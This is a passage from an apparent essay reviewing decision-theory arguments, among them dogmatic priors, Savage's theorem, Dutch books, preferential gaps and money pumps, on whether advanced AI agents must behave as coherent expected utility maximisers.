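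The observer doesn't know the agent's prior and may try any prior that fits. Ngo concluded that for any finite record of actions, some "pathological prior" would justify it. This is true even if the observer knows exactly what the agent wants.

### A hundred openings of an empty door

An agent stands in front of two doors and can open one at each step. Its utility is 1 if it ever gets a prize and 0 otherwise. It opens the left door 100 times, finds nothing each time and never tries the right door.

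Now consider the hypothesis that the doors work like a combination lock. The prize will arrive after the agent has opened the left door 100 times in a row, and opening the right door before then will lock the prize away forever. Suppose the agent assigns this hypothesis a prior probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 among all the others.

- The hypothesis predicts that the agent will find nothing at each of the 100 openings, so no observation counts against it and its probability never falls below 0.9.
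- If the agent keeps opening the left door, it expects to get the prize with a probability of at least 0.9.
- If it opens the right door, it expects to get the prize with a probability of at most 0.1.

Opening the left door is therefore the best action every time. The same proof works for any finite record. It uses the hypothesis that the world responds to the recorded actions exactly as it did, that the prize arrives just after the record ends, and that the prize never arrives if the agent does anything else. Any prior that gives this hypothesis a probability above one half makes every recorded action the best one available.

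Shah made every policy coherent by choosing a different utility function for each, whereas here the utility function stays the same and the observer chooses the beliefs. The proof assumes that the prize can still arrive after the record ends. If the agent wanted the prize only within the first 50 openings, its choices in the last 50 would be coherent only because all its options were equally good.

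If the observer later finds that the agent has opened the left door 200 times, the original hypothesis has failed, but the prize could come after the 200th opening under another prior. A single prior can even justify opening the left door forever. Suppose the agent is sure that the right door is always empty, and believes that the prize will appear at the nth opening of the left door with probability 1/(n(n + 1)). These probabilities add up to 1. After 100 failures, the next opening has only a 1/102 chance of success, but the agent still expects the prize to appear eventually.

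### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a prior can have the same effect as these narrow ones even if it gives every computable hypothesis some probability. They studied AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives each a positive prior probability, updates by Bayes' rule and maximises its expected reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less.

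Leike and Hutter take any computable policy π and any such prior ξ. They define an environment that behaves as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. Their "dogmatic prior" is a mixture that gives this environment a relative weight of 1 and ξ a small positive relative weight ε. While the agent follows π, both make identical predictions, so no evidence can shift the weight from one to the other.

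If ε is 0.01, the agent always gives the punishing environment a probability of 1/1.01, or about 99%. Since the best possible value is 1, deviating is worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. The agent therefore sticks to π as long as it expects π to yield more than 0.01. If it expects less, it may deviate. For an agent that cares about only a finite number of steps, Leike and Hutter can make ε small enough that it never deviates, so any policy is uniquely optimal under some prior of this kind. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to sets of environments that do not include the mixture itself.

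The resulting behaviour can be very poor. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 each time it correctly guesses the next binary digit in a sequence. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third digit right, although random guessing would get about half right. The agent accurately predicts the rewards of its own policy and never learns what it would have gained by acting differently.

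Leike and Hutter also construct a prior under which all policies have the same expected value. In the two-door example, the agent would believe that a hidden fair coin decides at each step whether its choices are swapped, so choosing left is as likely to open the right door as the left one. Its actions then make no difference to what it expects, so everything it does is optimal.

Leike and Hutter proved that no policy is dominated when policies are compared across all computable environments. For any two policies that respond differently to some history, there is an environment that produces this history and then always rewards the first policy and never the second. An argument that incoherent agents follow dominated strategies therefore has to limit which environments count as possible.

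One such limit that does help is to assume the agent knows it is in an MDP where no mistake is permanent. If it also looks far enough ahead, Bayesian updating leads it towards optimal behaviour in the long run. Leike and Hutter's punishing environment doesn't meet this condition, because an agent that deviates once loses all its future rewards. But some real-world mistakes are permanent, and a guarantee about the long run doesn't rule out any finite record of behaviour.

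### What choices reveal about beliefs

Savage's theorem of 1954 seems to offer a way out, because it derives both beliefs and desires from preferences. Its basic objects are states of the world, which the agent can't control, and outcomes, which it cares about. An act assigns an outcome to each state. For example, going for a walk without an umbrella assigns "miserable wet stroll" to rain and "very comfortable stroll" to no rain. If the agent's preferences over acts satisfy Savage's axioms, they fit the maximisation of

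Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where f is an act and the sum runs over all states s. The probability function P is unique, and the utility function u is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

The method infers an agent's beliefs from its bets. If an agent would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize, it presumably thinks heads is more likely. The axioms include transitivity, completeness and a version of independence, but the inference also needs further assumptions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out.

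| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| All acts | The agent has preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states |
| State neutrality | The agent ranks outcomes in the same order whichever state occurs |
| Prize independence | The size of the prize does not affect which event the agent would rather bet on |
| Some preference | The agent is not indifferent between all acts |
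| Fine division | The agent can divide the states into events with arbitrarily small probabilities |

The first assumption covers acts that nobody could perform, such as one that produces a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reports that later work obtained essentially the same theorem with only two acts that give the same outcome in every state. Even so, the theorem requires far more preferences than we can observe in any agent's behaviour. In the door example, a state has to specify what would happen after every possible sequence of openings, and an act is a complete policy. The observer has seen the agent carry out one policy and has no evidence of how it ranks the others.

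The independence axiom is also a problem because it is plausible only if the agent's choice of act doesn't affect how likely each state is. Anyone describing the decision must therefore already know something about the agent's beliefs, namely which events it considers independent of its actions.

Even a complete set of preferences does not settle what the agent believes. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows why with a simple identity:

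p(s) × u(x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(x).

We can replace the probabilities p with any nonzero probabilities q and keep every act's expected utility the same by multiplying the utility of each outcome in state s by p(s)/q(s). For example, an agent's indifference between receiving $10 if it rains and receiving $10 if it stays dry has at least three possible explanations.

| Probability of rain | Utility of $10 in rain | Utility of $10 in dry weather | Expected utility of either bet |
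|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | 3/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 9/10 | 5/9 | 5 | 1/2 |

The agent might think rain and dry weather equally likely. It might think rain less likely but value money more when it rains, perhaps because it would need a taxi. Or it might think rain more likely but value money less when it rains. All three explanations satisfy state neutrality, because more money is better in both kinds of weather. Savage's probabilities are unique only if we also assume that an outcome has exactly the same utility in every state, which the agent's choices cannot confirm.

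Some economists think that choices can reveal beliefs only if the agent can influence which state occurs. Baccelli argues that such influence isn't always necessary, and that inferring beliefs from choices is less of a problem for theories other than expected utility. This is little help to the argument about AI, because that argument concerns expected utility maximisers.

### Dominated acts under Savage's axioms

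Some writers on AI also rely on Savage's axioms to argue that a coherent agent avoids dominated strategies. Li's April 2026 LessWrong post, *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, presents a proof, developed with Jingni Yang, that the axioms do not guarantee this.

A lottery with infinitely many tickets, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, illustrates the idea. One ticket will win, and the agent gives each ticket a probability of 0. Savage allows this because his probabilities need only be finitely additive, meaning that they must add up correctly for finitely many separate events but not for infinitely many. One act pays nothing, and another pays 1/n dollars if ticket n wins. The second act pays more whichever ticket wins. But the first hundred tickets together have a probability of 0, and every later ticket pays less than a cent, so if utility equals money, the second act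 has an expected value of less than a cent. The same reasoning with more tickets puts its expected value below any positive amount, so it must be 0, and the two acts tie.

Li and Yang's theorem shows that every agent satisfying Savage's axioms has ties of this kind if the set of states is countable, meaning that the states can be listed as a first, a second and so on. Savage's axioms require infinitely many states and give each one a probability of 0, because any event with a positive probability must contain another event half as likely. For larger infinite sets, the proof also uses the axiom of constructibility, which is not a standard axiom of set theory.

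The result is less damaging than the post's title makes it sound. The dominated act ties with a better one, so the agent may choose either, but the agent would not pay to exchange the better act for the worse. Li leaves open whether anyone could exploit this indifference. The construction also needs acts with infinitely many different outcomes. In reply to a commenter, Li agreed that the theorem no longer applies if probabilities are countably additive and cover only a restricted set of events, as in most applied work. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a paper on the ICML 2026 website, states a closely related result and lists several assumptions that block it, including an explicit axiom against choosing dominated acts.

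The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that an AI with finitely many possible inputs and outcomes will choose dominated acts. It does show that ruling out such choices in general requires an assumption beyond Savage's axioms.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

An agent that opens the same empty door a hundred times might also be bad at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skills, biases and false beliefs. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

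The agent at the doors has many such descriptions:

| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| The prize | Badly, because it never learns that the door is empty |
| To avoid the prize | Like the planner above, but as if its goal were the opposite |
| To open the left door | Perfectly |
| Not to open the left door | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | It opens the left door whatever it wants |

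The last kind of planner ignores the reward function, so it produces the observed policy when paired with any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's environment and entire policy, so watching for longer would not help. They add that a helper who tries to serve the agent's wishes on this basis risks serving it very badly, because whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible case.

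The belief-based definition avoids most of these descriptions by assuming one planner, a perfect Bayesian maximiser. But an observer then has to explain every mistake the agent makes through its prior. For example, if an agent forgets that it has already opened a door, the observer can describe it as having a perfect memory but expecting what is behind the door to change.

Preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, as scientists usually do, is not enough to pick out the right description of an agent. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that specifies a planner and a reward function can also compute the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines of code can turn the policy into a reward for following it, combined with a planner that always takes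 the action with the highest immediate reward. This trivial description is therefore never much more complex than the simplest one that fits. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also adds very little complexity, so simplicity can't distinguish between an agent that wants the prize and one that wants to avoid it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the description most people would accept for a human is much more complex than the trivial ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. They cite the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality as support. They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want, but the assumptions may not fit an AI with a very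 different design.

### Restricting the prior

The most direct fix is to allow only reasonable priors. This would exclude the combination-lock hypothesis, since few people would believe it of two ordinary doors. But someone who reloads the same web page 100 times in the hope that concert tickets will go on sale may be acting sensibly. Whether persistence is reasonable depends on how doors and web pages work, so observers have to judge the agent by their own view of the world. Ngo objected that "reasonable" is vague and that people disagree about what it means.

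The repair works better when the observer knows how the agent's beliefs arose. If programmers build the rules of chess into a program, nobody can excuse a bad move by supposing the program believed in different rules. The program may still misjudge a position because it can't search every line of play. Its developers can measure that failure but have to describe it as a flaw in planning.

A simplicity prior looks less subjective. It gives a hypothesis a probability of roughly 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. If an agent chooses doors by 100 coin tosses, a lock that opens only for that sequence takes about 100 bits to describe. The hypothesis that such a lock exists therefore gets a probability of around 1 in 10³⁰. A lock that opens after 100 left turns is much simpler to describe. But "the prize is behind the right door" is simpler still, so an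 agent in a hurry would probably try that door early.

However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could design a language in which a favoured description is a single character. The choice of language matters little in the long run for predicting a sequence, because changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter showed that no such guarantee holds for choosing actions, because an agent never sees what would have followed from the actions it avoided, whereas a predictor sees the correct answer whatever it guessed.

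One could require the language to be close to an ordinary one, so that a short program can translate between them. Leike and Hutter calculated that, with ε at 0.01, someone using the dogmatic language needs only 7 extra bits to run programs in the ordinary language. The translator in the other direction has to include a description of the policy, which is short for a policy such as "always open the left door". The requirement also depends on first choosing an ordinary language, and Leike and Hutter report that an earlier attempt to identify a natural one failed.

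An observer could instead find out the agent's beliefs separately, for example by offering bets. An agent with the combination-lock prior should pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if 100 left openings produce the prize. If it refused to pay even 10 cents, the observer would have some evidence against that prior. But the agent might value money less if it had the prize, or believe that placing a bet would jam the lock. The observer has to rule out these explanations using something other than bets.

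Another way to learn an agent's beliefs is to ask it, and some decision theorists accept that beliefs can't be identified without evidence of this kind. Developers can also ask many copies of an AI the same question, so that no answer affects the next. But answers about beliefs are no easier to trust than answers about preferences, and language models often give probabilities that contradict each other.

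Developers with access to an AI's internal workings can also look for its beliefs directly. They often use a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from a neural network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it to choose actions. Developers can test whether it does by altering the activity. If they change the agent's internal estimate to represent the left door as empty, and the agent then turns to the right door, they have better evidence that the estimate works as a belief.

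Such a test could support or undermine a particular explanation of the agent's behaviour, which a record of its actions alone could not do. But it falls well short of recovering a prior, because a prior covers how the world would respond to every possible course of action, and a probe detects only what its designers trained it to detect. The designers also have to decide which of the network's internal signals count as beliefs and which as desires, so they still face the problem of separating the two.

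### Dutch books

Philosophers have long used betting losses to argue for limits on belief. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair individually but that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose an agent gives a 60% probability to the prize being behind the left door and 60% to its being behind the right door, although it can't be behind both. The agent considers 60 cents a fair price for a bet on either door that pays $1 if it wins. If it buys both bets, it pays $1.20 and gets back at most $1.

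The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that any agent whose betting odds violate the laws of probability is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Conversely, with some restrictions on the bets, odds that obey these laws never allow a guaranteed loss. The argument is limited because an agent can refuse to bet. Many philosophers therefore treat the loss as a sign that the agent is inconsistent, valuing the same prospects in two incompatible ways at once.

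The philosopher David Lewis devised a similar argument for updating by Bayes' rule. Suppose a light above the door will turn green or red, with equal probability, and the agent thinks the prize is 80% likely if the light is green. Bayes' rule requires the agent to move to 80% if it sees green, but it plans to move to only 60%. A bookmaker who knows the plan sells the agent three bets at prices it considers fair.

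| Bet | Price | Agent's receipts if red | Agent's receipts if green |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 if the light is green and there is a prize | $0.40 | $0 | Sells the bet back for $0.60 |
| $0.80 if the light is red | $0.40 | $0.80 | $0 |
| $0.20 if the light is green | $0.10 | $0 | $0.20 |
| Total | $0.90 | $0.80 | $0.80 |

If the light is green, the agent values the first bet at only 60 cents and sells it back at that price. The agent loses 10 cents whichever colour appears.

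This argument is weaker than the one about beliefs at a single time. The bookmaker needs to know in advance how the agent will update, so an agent without a fixed plan may violate Bayes' rule and still avoid a guaranteed loss. Changing an opinion between Monday and Tuesday is also not inconsistent in the way that holding incompatible opinions on Monday is. At most, the argument shows a conflict between the agent's present beliefs and its present plan for changing them.

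The argument also depends on what the agent might learn. Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* shows that even agents who follow Bayes' rule can suffer a sure loss if the possible pieces of evidence overlap. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and the agent will learn either that it isn't behind door 1 or that it isn't behind door 3. Updating on either statement raises the probability of door 2 from 1/3 to 1/2. A bookmaker can buy a $1 bet on door 2 from the agent for 33 cents before the agent hears a statement, then sell it back for 50 cents afterward, whichever statement it hears. To avoid this loss, the agent has to consider how it came to hear one statement rather than the other.

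The same kind of argument also supports an implausible rule called Reflection, which requires people to trust their own future opinions. Suppose someone has taken a drug that will make them believe in an hour that they can fly. Under Reflection, they should consider it likely that they can fly, given that they will believe it. Refusing is sensible, but a bookmaker can set up a series of bets that guarantees a loss for anyone who refuses. An AI that expects its developers to train a false belief into it would be in a similar position.

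*Diachronic Dutch book arguments* concludes that arguments based on bets made over time can mislead us, and criticises one proposed test for telling the good ones from the bad. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) defends the argument for Bayes' rule by denying that people who violate Reflection face a sure loss, once we define "sure loss" properly. So philosophers still disagree about whether the argument for updating by Bayes' rule succeeds.

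Coherence relative to an agent's beliefs places no limit on the agent's prior. The agent that opens the left door 100 times has probabilities that add up correctly, and it updates them exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Someone who knows that the door will stay empty can win money from the agent by betting against the prize, but a bookmaker who knows only what the agent knows can't construct a set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss.

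## Whether avoiding exploitation or being trained makes an agent coherent

A trader can drain money from an agent with cyclic preferences, and a bookmaker can guarantee a loss for one whose beliefs break the laws of probability. The argument about AI depends on the more general claim that any agent that cannot be modelled as an expected utility maximiser is vulnerable to some loss of this kind. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that nobody has proved this, because the theorems that writers on AI cite establish other things.

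| Theorem or argument | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker and Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit an expected utility maximiser | Losses play no part in it |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It concerns neither losses nor preferences |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break certain rules expose an agent to a sure loss | They place no limits on preferences |
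| Complete class theorem | A policy escapes domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest to the general claim. Suppose an agent can carry a good umbrella, a torn one or none. The good umbrella is worth 5 to the agent and the torn one 4, whatever the weather. Carrying none is worth 0 in rain and 8 in dry weather. The good umbrella dominates the torn one. Each of the other two choices maximises expected utility for some probability of rain: carrying the good umbrella does so if the probability is at least 3/8, and carrying none does so if it is at most 3/8. The proof treats every policy as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in different circumstances. It then finds a flat surface separating the available points from those that would beat the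 agent's policy, and the slope of the surface gives the probabilities. As Thornley told a critic, an agent with incomplete preferences has no such utilities, so the first step of the proof fails.

Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from the avoidance of losses. Thornley replies that Omohundro overlooked completeness and continuity, and so mistook the absence of cycles for transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C, has no cycle in its preferences but still violates transitivity. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four axioms in 2022, but they rest on assumptions about how an agent makes a series of choices, and those assumptions may be false of an AI.

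Several critics objected to Thornley's title. One compared it to saying there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of the famous ones do not always hold. The same critic doubted that anyone believed the claim Thornley was attacking, since a powerful AI could easily violate an axiom in some situation that never comes up. Thornley answered that the target was a weaker claim, that every agent whose behaviour does not fit that of a maximiser follows a dominated strategy in at least one situation, even if that situation never arises. None of the existing theorems implies this weaker claim, whatever readers choose to call them.

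### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's counterexample is an agent that violates completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them, ranking them exactly equal. Indifference can be recognized by the fact that any small improvement to either option makes the agent prefer it. For example, someone choosing between two pots that each contain $10 has no preference, but if a dollar is added to either pot, they will prefer that one.

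Now offer a choice between a Fabergé egg, A, and the person's long-lost wedding album, B. They may again have no preference. Add a dollar to the egg and call the result A+. They prefer A+ to A, of course, but a dollar may not be enough to make them prefer A+ to the album. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function fits it:

- No preference between A and B requires u(A) = u(B).
- No preference between A+ and B requires u(A+) = u(B).
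- Preferring A+ to A requires u(A+) > u(A).

Having to choose between the egg and the album does not remove the gap, since a person may pick one arbitrarily. An observer who sees only that choice cannot tell a gap from indifference. The observer can use the extra dollar to tell them apart, provided the observer treats the egg and the album as the same options each time.

One critic found such an agent unnatural, arguing that an AI capable of reflection would surely work out whether it valued the egg or the album more. The critic thought it would not toss a coin to choose between A and B, and another to choose between A+ and B, yet always take A+ over A. Other commenters suggested how gaps in an AI's preferences might arise. Comparing every pair of options may take too much computing power, the AI may learn its values from people whose own preferences have gaps, or its designers may tell it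 to take a default action when a situation looks unfamiliar.

An AI could also have several aims. Suppose one part of it wants apples and another wants bananas, and the AI prefers one basket to another only if at least one part gains and neither loses. It then has no preference between three apples with one banana and one apple with three bananas. Adding an apple to the first basket still leaves it with no preference, because the part that wants bananas would lose by choosing that basket over the second.

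### A pump that needs cooperation

Let A− be the egg with a small scratch. The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between A− and the album. It starts with A, and a trader offers to swap A for the album and then the album for A−. The agent has no reason to refuse either trade, but if it makes both, it ends up with a scratched egg when it could have kept an unscratched one. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this money pump in 1997.

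However, the agent has no reason to accept the trades either. The agent with cyclic preferences in the fruit market wanted every swap, but this one can stop at any point without acting against its preferences. Thornley therefore proposes that an agent should never choose an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A for the album will then refuse A−, and the trader gains nothing.

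*There are no coherence theorems* proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A and moves on to a choice between B and C, where the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. The rule would force the agent to act against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then C would also be worse than A, by transitivity, and the agent would not have turned down A for a choice between two worse options.

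Gustafsson has a stronger pump, in which the agent's preferences seem to compel it to lose. It assumes that what is rational at one point in a series of choices cannot depend on options the agent has already passed up. If so, an agent holding the album (B) may always swap it for the scratched egg (A−), even if it gave up A earlier. It can then avoid that result only by keeping A whenever the alternative is a later choice between A− and B. Gustafsson builds the stronger pump from this requirement. But the pump supports a prediction about AI only if advanced agents in fact follow the principle, and an agent that follows Thornley's rule violates it, because its choices depend on what it turned down earlier.

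A commenter also objected to Gustafsson's requirement, arguing that someone with no preference between an apple and a banana need not prefer the banana to a gamble that will probably give them the apple but has a tiny chance of giving them a slightly worse banana. If the person valued the two fruits exactly equally, that small risk would be enough to make them prefer the banana, but this person hasn't ranked the fruits at all, even as equals.

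In an earlier post, *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth suggested a simpler rule, under which an agent trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. This also defeats the trader with the scratched egg. But suppose the trader offers the album for A, and then A+ for the album. Wentworth's agent refuses the first trade and keeps A when it could have had A+. Thornley's rule, taken literally, does not prevent this either, since it concerns only options that the agent has already turned down. To avoid the loss, the agent must compare whole plans at the start and discard any plan whose outcome is worse than another plan's.

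### The price of the rule

The rule also needed a correction. Suppose an agent turns down a guaranteed $10 for a gamble that pays $100 with 90% probability and $1 otherwise, and it loses. Someone then offers the agent $9 in exchange for the $1. The original rule forbids this sensible trade, because $9 is worse than the $10 the agent turned down. After a commenter raised a case like this, Thornley restricted the rule to situations where no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

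A harder problem is that an agent may not foresee its later choices. It might turn down an egg on Monday and an album on Tuesday, then have to choose on Wednesday between a scratched egg and a torn album. The rule forbids both, because each is worse than something the agent turned down. Thornley points out that complete preferences do not protect an agent from surprises either. For example, an agent might pass up A because it expects a choice between A+ and A−, and then find that the real choice is between A− and something worse still. It ends up with something it likes less than A because its expectation was mistaken.

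This reply is right about surprises in general, but a maximiser has an advantage against the trader with the scratched egg. If it ranks the egg and the album equal, it must prefer the album to a scratched egg, so it refuses the last trade even if it has forgotten the earlier one and doesn't know what will come next. An agent with gaps in its preferences needs a memory to get the same protection. One critic urged Thornley to account for the resources that memory uses, and to ask whether the agent could use them better. But an agent that fills in its gaps has to adopt an exchange rate between eggs and albums, and it may care about not having one.

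Thornley has become less sure that an AI will know its trades in advance, and accepts that an agent without this knowledge can lose money if its preferences are not transitive. Take the agent that prefers A to B and B to C, with a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it may take C, then pay a cent to move up to B and another to move up to A. It now has A, but two cents less than if it had taken A at once, as it would have done had it foreseen the offers. So there may be some reason to expect transitive preferences in advanced AI, even if there is none to expect complete ones.

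Foresight also makes this agent behave strangely. If A costs a cent and taking C leads to the two upgrades, the agent pays the cent for A, because it foresees that taking C would end with it paying two cents for A. If A is free and no upgrades follow C, it sometimes takes C. Adding the opportunities to upgrade after C therefore makes the agent less likely to choose C, and it pays a cent to avoid them. Thornley is inclined to call this irrational but notes that the agent never settles for something worse than another available option.

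### What the agent looks like from outside

Several critics replied that decision theory concerns only what an agent does. If an agent takes the egg and afterwards always acts consistently with that choice, an observer could equally say that it had complete preferences all along. Thornley accepts that once the agent has turned down the album for the egg, it must act as if it prefers the egg to a torn album. But it may still have no preference between the egg and a slightly better album, or between the album and a slightly better egg. After enough varied choices, it would act as if its preferences were complete, but that could take a very long time or never happen.

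The reply also depends on what the agent's preferences are about. Every policy maximises some utility function over whole trajectories, so in that sense the agent was already a maximiser. But Thornley points out that to predict whether an agent with cyclic tastes in ice cream will stop paying for swaps, an observer must first decide whether its preferences are about flavours or sequences of trades. If the observer chooses flavours, an agent with preferential gaps between them is not a maximiser.

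Another criticism in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems* was that agents with gaps in their preferences must forgo free money, which is also a way of being dominated. But an agent with no preference between an apple and a banana can still swap its apple for a banana and $10,000. It may decline to swap for a banana and a few cents, just as a dealer who buys at one price and sells at a higher one declines offers in between. If it declines, it keeps something it does not consider worse than what it was offered.

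A weaker kind of coherence remains defensible after this exchange. One commenter conjectured that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences behaves as if it had a collection of utility functions and picked one at random to maximise before each game. It strictly prefers one option to another only when every function in the collection agrees. Thornley said that this roughly matches a known theorem. In the case of the AI with two parts, one function might value apples at twice as much as bananas, and another might do the reverse. Whichever function the AI picks, it will not end up with a basket that both parts consider worse than another it could have had. It therefore avoids dominated strategies in each game, even though it has no permanent exchange rate between apples and bananas.

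Thornley grants that the most powerful agents people build may well be close to expected utility maximisers, perhaps because these are a simple and natural kind of agent. He disputes the claim that other powerful agents would have to become expected utility maximisers to avoid exploitation. This claim matters to anyone hoping to design an AI with deliberate gaps in its preferences, because if it were true, the threat of money pumps would give the AI a reason to undo the design.

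### A theorem without a trader

Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) does not use money pumps. Its theorem assigns value only to the final state and identifies the policies that are optimal only if all final states are equally good.

The proof works backwards from the final states. Each earlier state is worth as much as the best final state the agent can reach from it, and an optimal policy always moves to the most valuable state available. Suppose that at some step two different states both offer a move to P or Q, and the policy moves to P from one and to Q from the other. If the policy is optimal, P must be worth at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as P, so they must be worth the same. Longer chains of choices can also force equality. If the chains connect all the final states in both directions, the policy is optimal only for a constant utility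 function.

In the fruit market, suppose swaps are free, only the final fruit matters, and at the last step the agent can keep its fruit or swap it for the next one in the cycle. A policy of always swapping requires a banana to be at least as good as an apple, a cherry at least as good as a banana, and an apple at least as good as a cherry. All three must then be equally good, so the policy counts as incoherent unless we allow complete indifference.

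As with the trip around the Bay, whether the agent counts as coherent depends on what a state includes and which preferences over states are plausible. If each swap costs a cent and the state includes the agent's money, always swapping is optimal for an agent that wants to finish with as few cents as possible. Applying the theorem also requires knowing the agent's full policy, because a single run reaches only one final state.

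Wentworth and Lorell call the theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. They could easily extend it to actions with random results, but the proof fails completely if the agent cannot see its current state, as in a POMDP. The value of a situation then depends on what the agent knows as well as on its current state, and the agent may even store information in the world for later, for example by marking a door it has already opened. Wentworth and Lorell would also like a theorem that derives the agent's probabilities together with its values, as Savage's does.

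The restriction to final states matters a lot because, as the related post *coherence of caches and agents* notes, any way of valuing states would be justified by some utility function over short-term results. One commenter asked what separates the near future from the far. Another pointed out that many optimisers spend most of their effort inside a boundary, as animals do in keeping their bodies stable, though usually to achieve something later.

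### Pressure on the preferences an agent really has

Even if no theorem requires an agent to be coherent, sustained pressure might make it so. In the reply to Shah published by AI Impacts, Grace names three possible sources of pressure: the agent's own wish to stop wasting what it values, the efforts of the people or processes that create it, and competition from agents that waste less.

Grace accepts Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function, but denies that this settles how agents are likely to behave, because the point concerns logical implication rather than probability. Coherence could make some of the 128 policies in the three-step fruit market far more likely than others, even if it rules none out. Most agents that want money and fruit would probably stop paying for pointless swaps, and few would come to want one exact sequence of trades.

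The pressure also acts on the agent's real preferences, even if an observer could explain its behaviour by different ones. Grace imagines an assistant program that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. It now pays $6 a week for a membership no better than the original. An observer could say that the program enjoys agreeing to things. But if it really wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these wishes inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change.

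Grace illustrates the difference between behaviour and inner preferences with two parked cars. In the first, a couple are enjoying sitting together. In the second, one person wants to climb a mountain, their partner wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but the second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off.

Grace guesses that reform usually leaves an agent similar to how it began but less conflicted. Someone who is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire. A less conflicted agent wastes less effort, so it moves the world further in whatever direction it favours. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities, for example, will spend much of its time undoing its own work. If these guesses are right, pressure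 towards coherence is usually also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

In the ball example, an agent that buys a red ball for fifteen blue ones and later sells it for ten has lost five blue balls. It can prevent this by fixing the price at twelve, as Grace expects, or by following Thornley's rule and refusing to sell for ten because it remembers giving up fifteen. Both repairs stop the loss, but only the first produces a maximiser with a single price. Pressure against waste therefore favours complete preferences only when combined with something else, such as pressure towards simple designs or short memories.

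Grace does not claim that the pressure towards coherence is strong. Humans have been under it for hundreds of thousands of years without becoming coherent, although computers have quickly done other things that took evolution that long. It also isn't obvious that the pressure would affect a system without anything like preferences. Grace is unsure whether a thoroughly incoherent agent should want to become more coherent, even by its own standards. If its values are circular, it can find some comparison that favours almost any change, including one for the worse.

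### Missing definitions of inner preferences

In the discussion of the AI Impacts post, Ngo replied that Grace had relied on an undefined concept, because nobody yet knows what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser. Ngo did not call Grace's conclusion false. Shah had shown that a purely behavioural definition of expected utility maximisation fits every agent. Grace replaced it with a definition that refers to the agent's real preferences and beliefs, but a footnote identified preferences by whether something tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is again a description of behaviour.

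Ngo compared utility to health points in computer games. A character dies when its points run out, and someone could prove theorems about such games, such as that more points are always better. The idea corresponds to something real, since people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it would be a mistake to conclude that humans have health points or that the theorems explain human health.

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thought the analogy supported the other side. He argued that it would be a great advance if arguments about ideal triage showed that doctors should track a single number for each patient, with similar injuries lowering it by similar amounts, even if nobody had fully defined "damage". Ngo agreed that such a number could help doctors decide whom to treat first, but thought it would not help them design an artificial liver, which requires an understanding of cells, tissues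 and chemical processes. Similarly, utilities may help compare an agent's options without showing how an AI's concepts, instincts and desires produce its behaviour.

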